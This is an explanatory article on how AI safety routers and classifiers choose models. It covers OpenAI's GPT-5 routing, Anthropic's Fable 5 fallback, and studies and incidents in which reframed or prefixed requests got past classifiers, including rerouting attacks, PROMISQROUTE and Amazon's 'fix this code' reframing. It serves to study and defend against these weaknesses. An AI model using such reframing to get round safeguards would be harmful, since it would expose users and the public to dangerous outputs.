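If the scores are true probabilities, so that about 30% of requests scoring 0.3 really concern doses, the best threshold follows from two costs. Let m be the cost of leaving a dose question with the fast model, and f the cost of diverting any other question. On average, diverting a request costs (1 − s)f and leaving it costs s × m. Diverting is at least as good when s × m ≥ (1 − s)f, which gives

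t = f / (f + m).

If failing to divert a dose question is 19 times as bad as diverting a prompt needlessly, the threshold t is 0.05. But scores are often poor estimates of probability, so an engineer would also test several thresholds on labelled examples.

The company also has to decide what x includes. If the pupil follows up with "and for a twelve-year-old?", a check on that message alone finds no mention of medicine. Checking the whole conversation picks up the earlier question about paracetamol, but may keep flagging later questions about French verbs because the paracetamol question is still there. A classifier can also score the answer, either while the model is writing it or when it is complete.

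OpenAI and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) describe their routing in public documents. None of the documents discussed here gives a formula or a threshold, so describing their routing as a score compared with a threshold is a simplification.

### GPT-5 and the difficulty of a question

At GPT-5's launch, the router chose mainly between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the two models answered instead.

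OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and how often answers were correct, so the same message could go to a different model a few months later. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a report on the launch, lists the router's architecture among the details OpenAI did not disclose. The router's score might have estimated how much the slower model would improve an answer, with the threshold set where the improvement justified the extra time and cost, but this is a guess.

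The router's choice also affected safety. OpenAI added known jailbreaks to harmful test requests and measured how often each model avoided an unsafe answer. On requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided one 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main, the fast model, 93.4%, so unsafe answers were about 13 times as common from gpt-5-main.

OpenAI described the router as working behind the scenes, Fortune (2025) reported. Paying users could avoid it by selecting GPT-5 Thinking from a menu.

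OpenAI has since dropped much of this design. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically switching free and Go users to reasoning models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. By late October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described a slider that lets paying users choose how much the model thinks. Automatic extra thinking remained a setting in ChatGPT Business. Some automatic switching still depends on usage. For example, when subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking.

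### ChatGPT's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The company said its tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and better resist adversarial prompts.

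By the end of the month, users were complaining about the switches. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), a broader description than acute distress. He said that the system routed each message separately and that any switch was temporary. A reasoning model, or a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects, would answer the sensitive message, and the user's usual model could answer later ones. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

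On 3 October, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. It had retrained GPT-5 Instant with guidance from mental health experts, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. Sensitive messages from users who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would go to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond sooner. OpenAI did not announce any change to what triggered the switch.

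The choice of model mattered a great deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the retrained GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. It also estimates that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

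OpenAI acknowledged that detecting a useful share of such rare cases means tolerating some false positives. As with a rule that flags personas, even an accurate classifier may flag more people without such signs than with them when the cases are this rare.

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that paying users complained that they could not turn the routing off and that it was unclear when a switch had happened. Some switches were labeled, however. One user complained on OpenAI's forum that replies were marked "GPT-5 used" in conversations where they had selected GPT-4o, though the safety router may not have been the cause.

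Some users tried to work out the triggers. Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and technical data from ChatGPT in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Some of the data listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety". In one case, the selected model answered a plain request to distil the previous reply, but the safety model answered the same request when the user added praise and addressed ChatGPT as "Nexus", its persona's name.

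Lex concluded that emotional or persona-related language triggered the router. But a single comparison can't establish that, especially since the praise and the name were both new and the rest of the conversation may also have affected the routing. The Decoder reported on a second hidden model that users believed handled possibly illegal requests. Both model names come from users' observations, not from OpenAI's announcements.

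OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its October 2026 guide to ChatGPT's models does not mention the safety router, so it is unclear whether the company dropped the router or now uses it with newer models.

### Claude's classifiers and fallback models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with extra safeguards because it considered the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous to offer without them. Anthropic said that its safety classifiers look for potential misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and stop Fable from responding. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered flagged requests instead, an arrangement known as fallback. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

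Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current procedure in the Claude apps. Classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, memory, web search results and material from connected services, so they can flag text the user never typed. When they flag a request that qualifies for fallback, the app runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer.

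The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, whereas ChatGPT's safety routing worked separately for each message. After switching back to Fable, the user may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a less capable model.

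The destination depends on the subject and on the model that received the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar checks for two of the Opus models. As of late 2026, the documented destinations are:

| Selected model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Developing advanced language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
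|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

The column headings are broader than the rules. The checks on language model development cover only a small set of specialised tasks, and Opus 5.5 still answers everyday health questions. The last column covers attempts to make a model reveal its internal reasoning, which could help someone train a competing model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said requests its classifiers linked to such copying would go to Opus 4.8 instead, but it now blocks attempts to extract reasoning.

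Fallback works differently for developers who send requests to Claude from their own software. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request returns a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", unless the developer has set up a fallback. Developers can let Anthropic choose the model for each category, or name up to three models to try in order. In the notation above, this resembles several classifiers, each with its own score, threshold and destination.

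After a fallback, Anthropic's system records which model answered and, for about an hour, sends later requests in the conversation straight to that model, provided they also allow fallback. This avoids paying for another attempt by the original model that would probably fail, but an earlier message can then determine which model answers a harmless later one. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that when several AI agents work in one session, only the agent that receives the refusal changes model.

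A classifier can also intervene while the model is writing. If the application displays the text as it arrives and has fallback set up, the second model continues from where the first stopped. Otherwise, the second model starts again without the unfinished text. In both cases, the response records the switch.

The classifiers can use more than the text of a request. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on Opus 5, a probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and forwards any request it flags. Anthropic says it is also factoring in signs of an account's trustworthiness as it refines its safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5. Two people could then send identical text and get different treatment.

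Anthropic's prices roughly indicate where the classifiers make the most mistakes. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output if they concern biology, advanced language model development or extracting reasoning, and says these categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, which suggests that more of those blocked requests are harmless.

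### Checks that don't change the model

OpenAI has also used fallback for cybersecurity. In early 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* described classifiers that sent high-risk requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. Some of the checks applied to whole accounts, so a user's earlier requests could affect which model answered a new one. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, and was adding notices to tell users when their requests were rerouted.

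OpenAI's more recent documents put more emphasis on checking the request or the answer without changing the model. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an automated check may delay the response to some requests on these subjects, then release or withhold it. An earlier version, from June 2026, said that users might be able to retry on a faster, weaker model, and OpenAI promised that this option would never switch models silently. The earlier version also said that users who sent many potentially risky requests could temporarily have everything they sent checked, whatever the subject. The later version leaves out both details.

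OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the same model can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). A separate check can interrupt Astra during a task. Notebookcheck reported that users of ChatGPT and Codex then have to review the flagged action, while a task sent from a developer's own software stops.

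None of these company documents lists a persona, such as a search engine, as a routing condition in its own right. Most of the conditions concern subject, difficulty, distress or account history, although Anthropic's classifiers also screen for jailbreak attempts. If the pupil's search-engine role changes the route under rules like these, it is probably by changing how a classifier scores the request.

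## Why a changed frame can change the route

A router that works on text can only score the text it receives. The pupil's plain question about paracetamol and the search-engine version contain the same request, but with different words in different proportions. If the router's score depends on those words, the route can change, even if the pupil doesn't intend this or know that the service has a router.

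### A worked example

Suppose the homework company's learned rule uses two features of a message. One is m, the share of its words that concern doses. The other is f, which is 1 if the message reads as a formatting task and 0 if it doesn't. The rule combines them with invented weights:

z = −2 + 6m − 3f

Here z is the log-odds that the message is a dose question, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds. The router converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

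s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a threshold of 0.5, it picks the careful model whenever z is at least 0.

In "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?", four of the eight words (maximum, daily, dose and paracetamol) concern doses, so m is 0.5. If a pupil adds "Hi, I have a health assignment due tomorrow and I'm really stuck" before the question, the message has 20 words, still with four about doses, and m falls to 0.2. A search-engine version could be "Act as a search engine and show the results for this query, with page titles: maximum daily dose of paracetamol." It also has 20 words and an m of 0.2, but it reads as a formatting task as well.

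| Message | m | f | z | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | Careful |
| Plain question with extra wording | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.31 | Fast |
| Search-engine frame | 0.2 | 1 | −3.8 | 0.02 | Fast |

The chatty message goes to the fast model even without a persona. The search-engine frame lowers the share of dose words, which reduces the log-odds by 1.8, and makes the prompt look like a formatting task, which reduces them by another 3. Either change alone would be enough to send the prompt to the fast model. A formatting task with the same share of dose words as the plain question would score only 0.12.

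The negative weight on f is reasonable for a classifier to learn. Pupils who ask for a table or a bibliography mostly want help with layout, so few of the formatting tasks among the company's past questions would have been about medicine. The pattern held in the training examples, but the search-engine message is an exception to it.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't help. Under this formula, a plain question about French verbs, with no dose words, scores 0.12, so a threshold low enough to catch the search-engine version would also send every plain question to the careful model.

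Real classifiers use far more than two features. Assigning a role could also raise a score if, for example, the training examples included many jailbreaks that do so. How often a changed frame changes the route in practice has to be measured.

### What routers did with harmful requests

No published study appears to have tested a search-engine persona against a deployed safety router. The closest measurements are of routers designed to save money, which use a strong, expensive model only when a weaker, cheaper one seems unlikely to do as well.

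In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested five such routers. Three were open routers from the RouteLLM project, trained on 120,000 synthetic examples and about 80,000 comparisons between chatbots' answers. The other two were commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. The test questions included 50 harmful requests, as well as very easy maths and programming questions that the weak model could handle as well as the strong one. The table gives the share of questions that each router sent to its stronger model.

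| Router | Simple maths | Simple code | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98% | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 100% | 92% | 48% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 70% | 32% | 69.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 64% | 30% | 10% |

The open routers sent most of the easy maths to the strong model, apparently because they had learned to recognise a prompt's subject rather than its difficulty. Four of the five routers sent most of the harmful requests to the weaker model. In a test with Mistral-7B as the weak model and GPT-4o as the strong one, Mistral-7B complied with all the plain harmful requests and GPT-4o with none. But GPT-4o complied with 60% of the requests when they came with persuasive arguments.

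Developers trained these routers to predict which answer people would prefer, not to perform a safety task. People comparing two chatbots may have preferred an answer to a refusal, which would train a router to rate the weak model higher on harmful requests. This explanation is a guess, though Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data. The sample is small, and the compliance figures don't cover the models behind Amazon's routers.

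Another of their tests comes closer to a change of frame. They added maths or programming keywords to questions about writing, science and role-play that had gone to the weak model, and on average 98% of the routes changed. The keywords moved these questions to the stronger model, which is the opposite of what someone evading a safety rule would want, but the result still shows that a few words can outweigh everything else in a message.

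Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in the other direction in *RerouteGuard*. They used four RouteLLM routers and 250 harmful prompts, made up of 50 requests, each in plain form and in four jailbreak versions. The strong model, GPT-4o, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts, and the weak one, Mixtral-8x7B, to 76%. They set the thresholds so that each model received about half the prompts, then put specially generated text in front of the prompts to push them towards the weak model.

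Between 5.5% and 92.4% of the prompts that had gone to the strong model went to the weak one instead, depending on the router and the method. On the worst-affected router, the share of harmful answers rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. On another router, two of the three methods sent slightly more prompts to the strong model.

The change of model accounts for nearly all of the rise on the worst-affected router. If the weak model answers a share w of the prompts, the expected share of harmful answers is

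0.76w + 0.104(1 − w).

This gives 43.2% with w at 0.5 and 73.5% with w at 0.962, the share after the attack. Both figures are within half a percentage point of the measured ones, so the added text seems to have affected the router but done little to the models. If the two models had been equally safe, changing the route would have barely changed the number of harmful answers.

The added text had the least effect on the jailbreaks in the set that wrapped the request in nested fictional scenes, and on two routers it had almost none. A short addition may not change the score much when the frame is long. However, the measure counts only switches that the added text caused, so it doesn't show whether the fiction had already affected the route.

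Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that checks requests before they reach the router. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most comparisons mark it as different. The detector classified almost all the test requests correctly in about 9 milliseconds, but it wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely complex questions. When attackers with full access to the detector designed their text to get past it as well, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded.

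The detector was trained on text designed to send simple questions to the strong model, some of it gibberish. A prompt that assigns a search-engine role is written in ordinary English, so there is little reason to expect this detector to flag it.

### The same request in different surroundings

The study closest to the pupil's case tested safety classifiers rather than routers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as an application might when it looks up documents for a model. Five classifiers judged each request with and without the passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% between classifiers. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong, and the rest corrected a mistake.

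A single added passage produced most of the effect and further ones added little, so the length of the added text doesn't seem to be the main reason. In the homework formula, by contrast, every extra word that isn't about doses lowers m a little more. Classifiers built on language models may therefore be more sensitive to a change in the kind of text they receive, which is closer to what f represents, than to dilution.

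Routers can also misroute unfamiliar text when nobody is attacking them. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) set thresholds on general chat so that about half the requests would go to the strong model. With the same thresholds, about 98% of the questions from a multiple-choice test and a set of school maths problems went there. Telling routers in plain words that a question was complex did not work well, but text found by automated search did. So a role would probably also have to affect these routers by changing the score.

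*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) tested how well the text of a request predicts which models will give a harmful answer to it, using 393 requests and 44 models. The score was the chance that a case that ended in harm was ranked above one that didn't, where 0.5 is guesswork. It was 0.86 when the test requests came from categories of harm in the predictor's training data, and 0.65 when whole categories were new.

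The tuned router hardly ever distinguished between requests in the new categories and usually sent them all to one model. Bhatti and Vaddina held back categories of harm rather than frames, so their figures don't apply directly to personas. But a safety router may well receive requests unlike its training examples, and one that does well on familiar text may do much worse on those.

### Adversa AI's claim about GPT-5

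In August 2025, soon after GPT-5's launch, the security company Adversa AI claimed in *PROMISQROUTE* that short phrases asking for a quick reply or an older model could make ChatGPT's router choose a weaker model. The company reported that old jailbreaks worked again on that model.

The evidence consists of screenshots from a handful of conversations. In the most informative comparison, ChatGPT refused a complicated jailbreak on the default setting but complied very quickly once the testers put such a phrase at the start of the prompt. When they manually selected GPT-5 Thinking, it worked for almost a minute and then refused. Adversa AI took the quick reply as proof that a much smaller model had answered. But it acknowledged, about an earlier test, that it had no guarantee which model had produced the answer.

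Chance could also explain the result, since chat models can give different answers to the same prompt and the company gives no success rate over repeated attempts. The added phrase could also have affected the model rather than the router, for example by making the model spend less time on the request. A record of which model answered in many attempts, with and without the phrase, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

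The claim is partly plausible, because the router took account of explicit requests about effort, so a request for speed might well have led to the fast model, which was also the less safe one. But OpenAI's documentation described a choice among GPT-5 models, so it does not support the suggestion that the router could fall back on GPT-4. Adversa AI acknowledged that a smaller GPT-5 model might have answered.

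Later accounts added no evidence. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* quoted the company's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, but included no independent test and no reply from OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues mention the episode as a real attack without testing it. OpenAI has since dropped much of that routing design, so the original test would be hard to repeat. The phrases were requests for speed or a particular model, and none involved a search-engine persona.

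### What a small classifier can miss

A router has to cost less to run than it saves, so it is usually much smaller than the models it chooses between. A large model can recognize the search-engine message as the pupil's request for a dose and write a results page that includes the dose. A small router may have learned only that some words tend to occur in dose questions and others in formatting tasks, so it can misclassify the same message as a formatting task.

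Comparisons of safety classifiers support this explanation. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports that general models given a very simple instruction consistently detected misuse better than specialised commercial products. None of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use.

Small classifiers can also wrongly flag harmless prompts. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested specialised systems and general models on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The median specialised system flagged 50.4% of them, and the median general model flagged 14.2%. A search-engine role could therefore get the pupil's question flagged as easily as missed, depending on the classifier's training. The general models were much slower, with a median response time up to 37 times as long.

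Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Bhatti and Vaddina replaced a small text-reading model with one about 360 times larger, their score for prediction on new categories rose only from 0.61 to 0.69. They calculated that cost did not rule out the larger model, so some routers may be smaller than they need to be.

*MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes another option, SafeRoute, which normally uses a small safety classifier and calls a large one only for hard inputs. But a program still has to recognise which inputs are hard. If a frame makes a dose question look like an easy formatting task, the question may never reach the large classifier.

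### A theorem about filters

There is also a mathematical limit on what a fast filter can do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any program that generates a wide variety of harmless prompts, there is a second generator, about as fast, whose prompts can induce some language model to produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than that model can tell the two generators' prompts apart.

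The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These cryptographic puzzles are quick to make, but opening one takes a set amount of computation that must be done in sequence, so extra computers don't help. The second generator hides an instruction in such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as the normal variation among harmless prompts. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle. A filter that runs for much less time can't open it, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

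The theorem shows that a model with this weakness exists, not that every model has it. Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) report a practical counterpart in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*. They found that input checks on four commercial chat services missed harmful requests that the main models could understand.

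The search-engine frame is a much easier case because the pupil's query appears in plain English at the end of the message. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model and prompt, but a router that misses this question could simply have been trained on poor examples.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit for filters that check answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The limit applies where harm is difficult to recognise in the answer itself, such as a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that a filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, and a medicine dose on a page of search results is easy to recognise.

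### Checks that a frame should not affect

A frame should matter less when the system scores something the frame leaves unchanged, such as the bare request. If a program extracts "maximum daily dose of paracetamol" from the pupil's message, four of the five words concern doses and nothing suggests a formatting task. The homework formula then gives 0.94, higher than for the plain question. But the program has to interpret the message well enough to separate the request from the frame.

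Scoring each message in the conversation separately would also help, because the pupil asked the plain question first. If the router keeps the highest score, the 0.73 from that first message is enough to select the careful model. But if it joins the two messages into one text, only eight of the 28 words concern doses, the text still reads as a formatting task, and the score is 0.04. Checking earlier messages also wouldn't help if the pupil began with the search-engine message. Many routers don't use earlier messages at all. *MultiTurnRoute* surveys a range of designs, including SafeRoute, that decide on each input independently.

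The company could also check the answer. Whatever the frame, a results page that answers the pupil's question has to contain the dose. If a classifier found a dose, the company could have the careful model write a new answer. This takes extra time and costs extra money. The classifier also has to assess the content rather than the layout. If the company applied the homework formula to the results page, the formula would again subtract 3 for formatting, and the page would pass unless at least five-sixths of its words concerned doses.

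She and her colleagues found that changes in the request can also affect answer checks. They showed classifiers the same answers twice, once with the original request and once with the request plus Wikipedia passages, and the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. They labelled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong. Showing the classifier only the answer would remove that influence, but some answers, such as a bare number, mean little without the question.

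A router can also ignore the user's wording. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends basing routes on instructions that the application controls and on verified facts, such as the account type or the task that the calling program declares. The homework company could send everything from its health-education page to the careful model, and assigning the model a search-engine role would not change the route. But a pupil who asked about paracetamol on the French page would still get the fast model.

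## The Fable 5 case: an ordinary request and a safety classifier

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon asked Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, to review some code for security problems, and it refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it did. They had changed only the task, without assigning the model a persona, such as a search engine, or describing an imaginary scene. Yet within days the US government had restricted the model and Anthropic had withdrawn it.

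### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend software against attack. Because the safeguards were the main difference between the two, anyone who got around them could in principle use capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

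Amazon's researchers had found the problem, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic about it, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

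Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an official says the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, while a source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

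The government let a set of US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

### The same work described as a repair

Amazon's paper circulated privately. The fullest public description is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, in which its founder, Katie Moussouris, describes a copy Anthropic had shown her. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

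Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Both accounts may describe the same output, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. Neither account includes the number of attempts the researchers made or their success rate.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could therefore use repair requests to locate vulnerabilities. Comparing the code before and after the repair shows what was wrong with it, even if the model never lists the problems.

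The homework service could have the same problem. Suppose a pupil pastes in a draft first-aid leaflet that gives the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol and asks a model to correct any mistakes. A router might treat this as proofreading and choose the fast model, but a good answer has to include the right dose. The pupil isn't pretending anything, and may really want a correct leaflet.

This makes it hard to separate the frame from the bare request. The repair is the bare request when a programmer wants working code, but it is a frame around a request for vulnerabilities when someone is looking for a way into a system. The two people could send identical text, so telling them apart would require other evidence, such as who owns the code.

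The case suggests that describing a task differently can be enough to get past a refusal, even without assigning the model a role. It doesn't show how much a search-engine role would add. A detector for personas would have missed the request, and a detector for requests to fix code would flag much of what programmers use these models for.

It is also unclear whether the first refusal came from Fable 5's own training or from a safety classifier. Anthropic responded by training a better classifier, which suggests the request for repairs got past the existing ones.

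### Was it a jailbreak?

On 12 June, Anthropic called the technique a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. In Anthropic's tests over the next two weeks, several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that this was a borderline case, in which Fable 5 had done routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

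Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. In her view, the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. People who defend software need a model to fix a bug, explain why the fix matters and write tests for it, and removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing code. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn reported that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, but Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper.

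The government described the jailbreak as much more serious. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said it had broken the guardrails that separated Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks also said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this to Fox Business and said the company had never refused to fix anything.

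Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Neither Anthropic's nor Moussouris's description of Amazon's paper supports a claim that strong, though the government may have had other evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

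A suspicion that a group in China had got access to Mythos may also have prompted the controls, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told Semafor the White House had not raised this suspicion when the two discussed the jailbreak.

An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. But Herrera and Nolan report that the researchers documented their technique as a way for users to get past Fable's safety rails and obtain information useful in a cyberattack. Herrera and Nolan also cite sources familiar with Amazon who said Jassy had stressed to Bessent his concern about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

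Part of the disagreement is about what the safeguards were for. Fable 5 had refused the request for a review, so the researchers did get around a restriction. But after the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. Under that list, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk, and fixing simple or known ones is benign. By that standard, the safeguards didn't have to prevent most of what the researchers obtained.

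The exploit demonstration is a harder case, because the same list includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that Anthropic expects to block. Weaker models could write the same code, which suggests that it did little harm but doesn't explain why Fable 5 wrote it. The government therefore had some reason to call the demonstration a jailbreak, but not to say that it gave access to everything Mythos could do.

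### Another claimed bypass

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. They posted screenshots and said they had used several AI agents to extract useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems (*Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses run separately, so overcoming the model's refusals does not switch them off. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

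Anthropic did not say where the outputs that weren't from Fable 5 came from. They may have come from fallback, which sends a flagged request to a weaker model in the same conversation. If Opus 4.8 wrote some of the answers, the screenshots would show what a user could get from Opus 4.8, and the classifier on Fable 5 would have worked as intended. A record of which model wrote each answer would help settle the question, as it would for Adversa AI's screenshots of GPT-5.

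The security writer Bruce Schneier was less charitable, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within only days. Anthropic's reply depends on its own examination of the outputs and review of recent usage, which found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Its distinction between the model and the classifiers is sound, but an outsider can't easily check whether both held.

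### The safety margin

Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, and people can deliberately word a request to get past them. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In the invented homework-service example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would catch the chatty version of the paracetamol question but not the search-engine version.

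Anthropic says the margin also limits the damage from many successful jailbreaks. It calls a jailbreak minor when the user gets an answer to a request inside the margin, which is very unlikely to be harmful, or sometimes to an ambiguous request. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

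The argument is convincing for techniques that change a request's score only slightly, because only the requests nearest the threshold should then escape. It is weaker for a frame that changes the score a lot, since that could take a clearly harmful request past the whole margin.

Besides the margin, Anthropic trains the model to refuse, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards and, for Fable, keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thinks someone will probably find one eventually.

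### What the retrained classifier cost

Although Anthropic thought the behaviour in Amazon's report was low-risk, it worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may provide information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

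The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for other ways of describing the same work. Bhatti and Vaddina's tests of routers on unfamiliar categories are a reason not to assume that a classifier will do equally well on these other descriptions.

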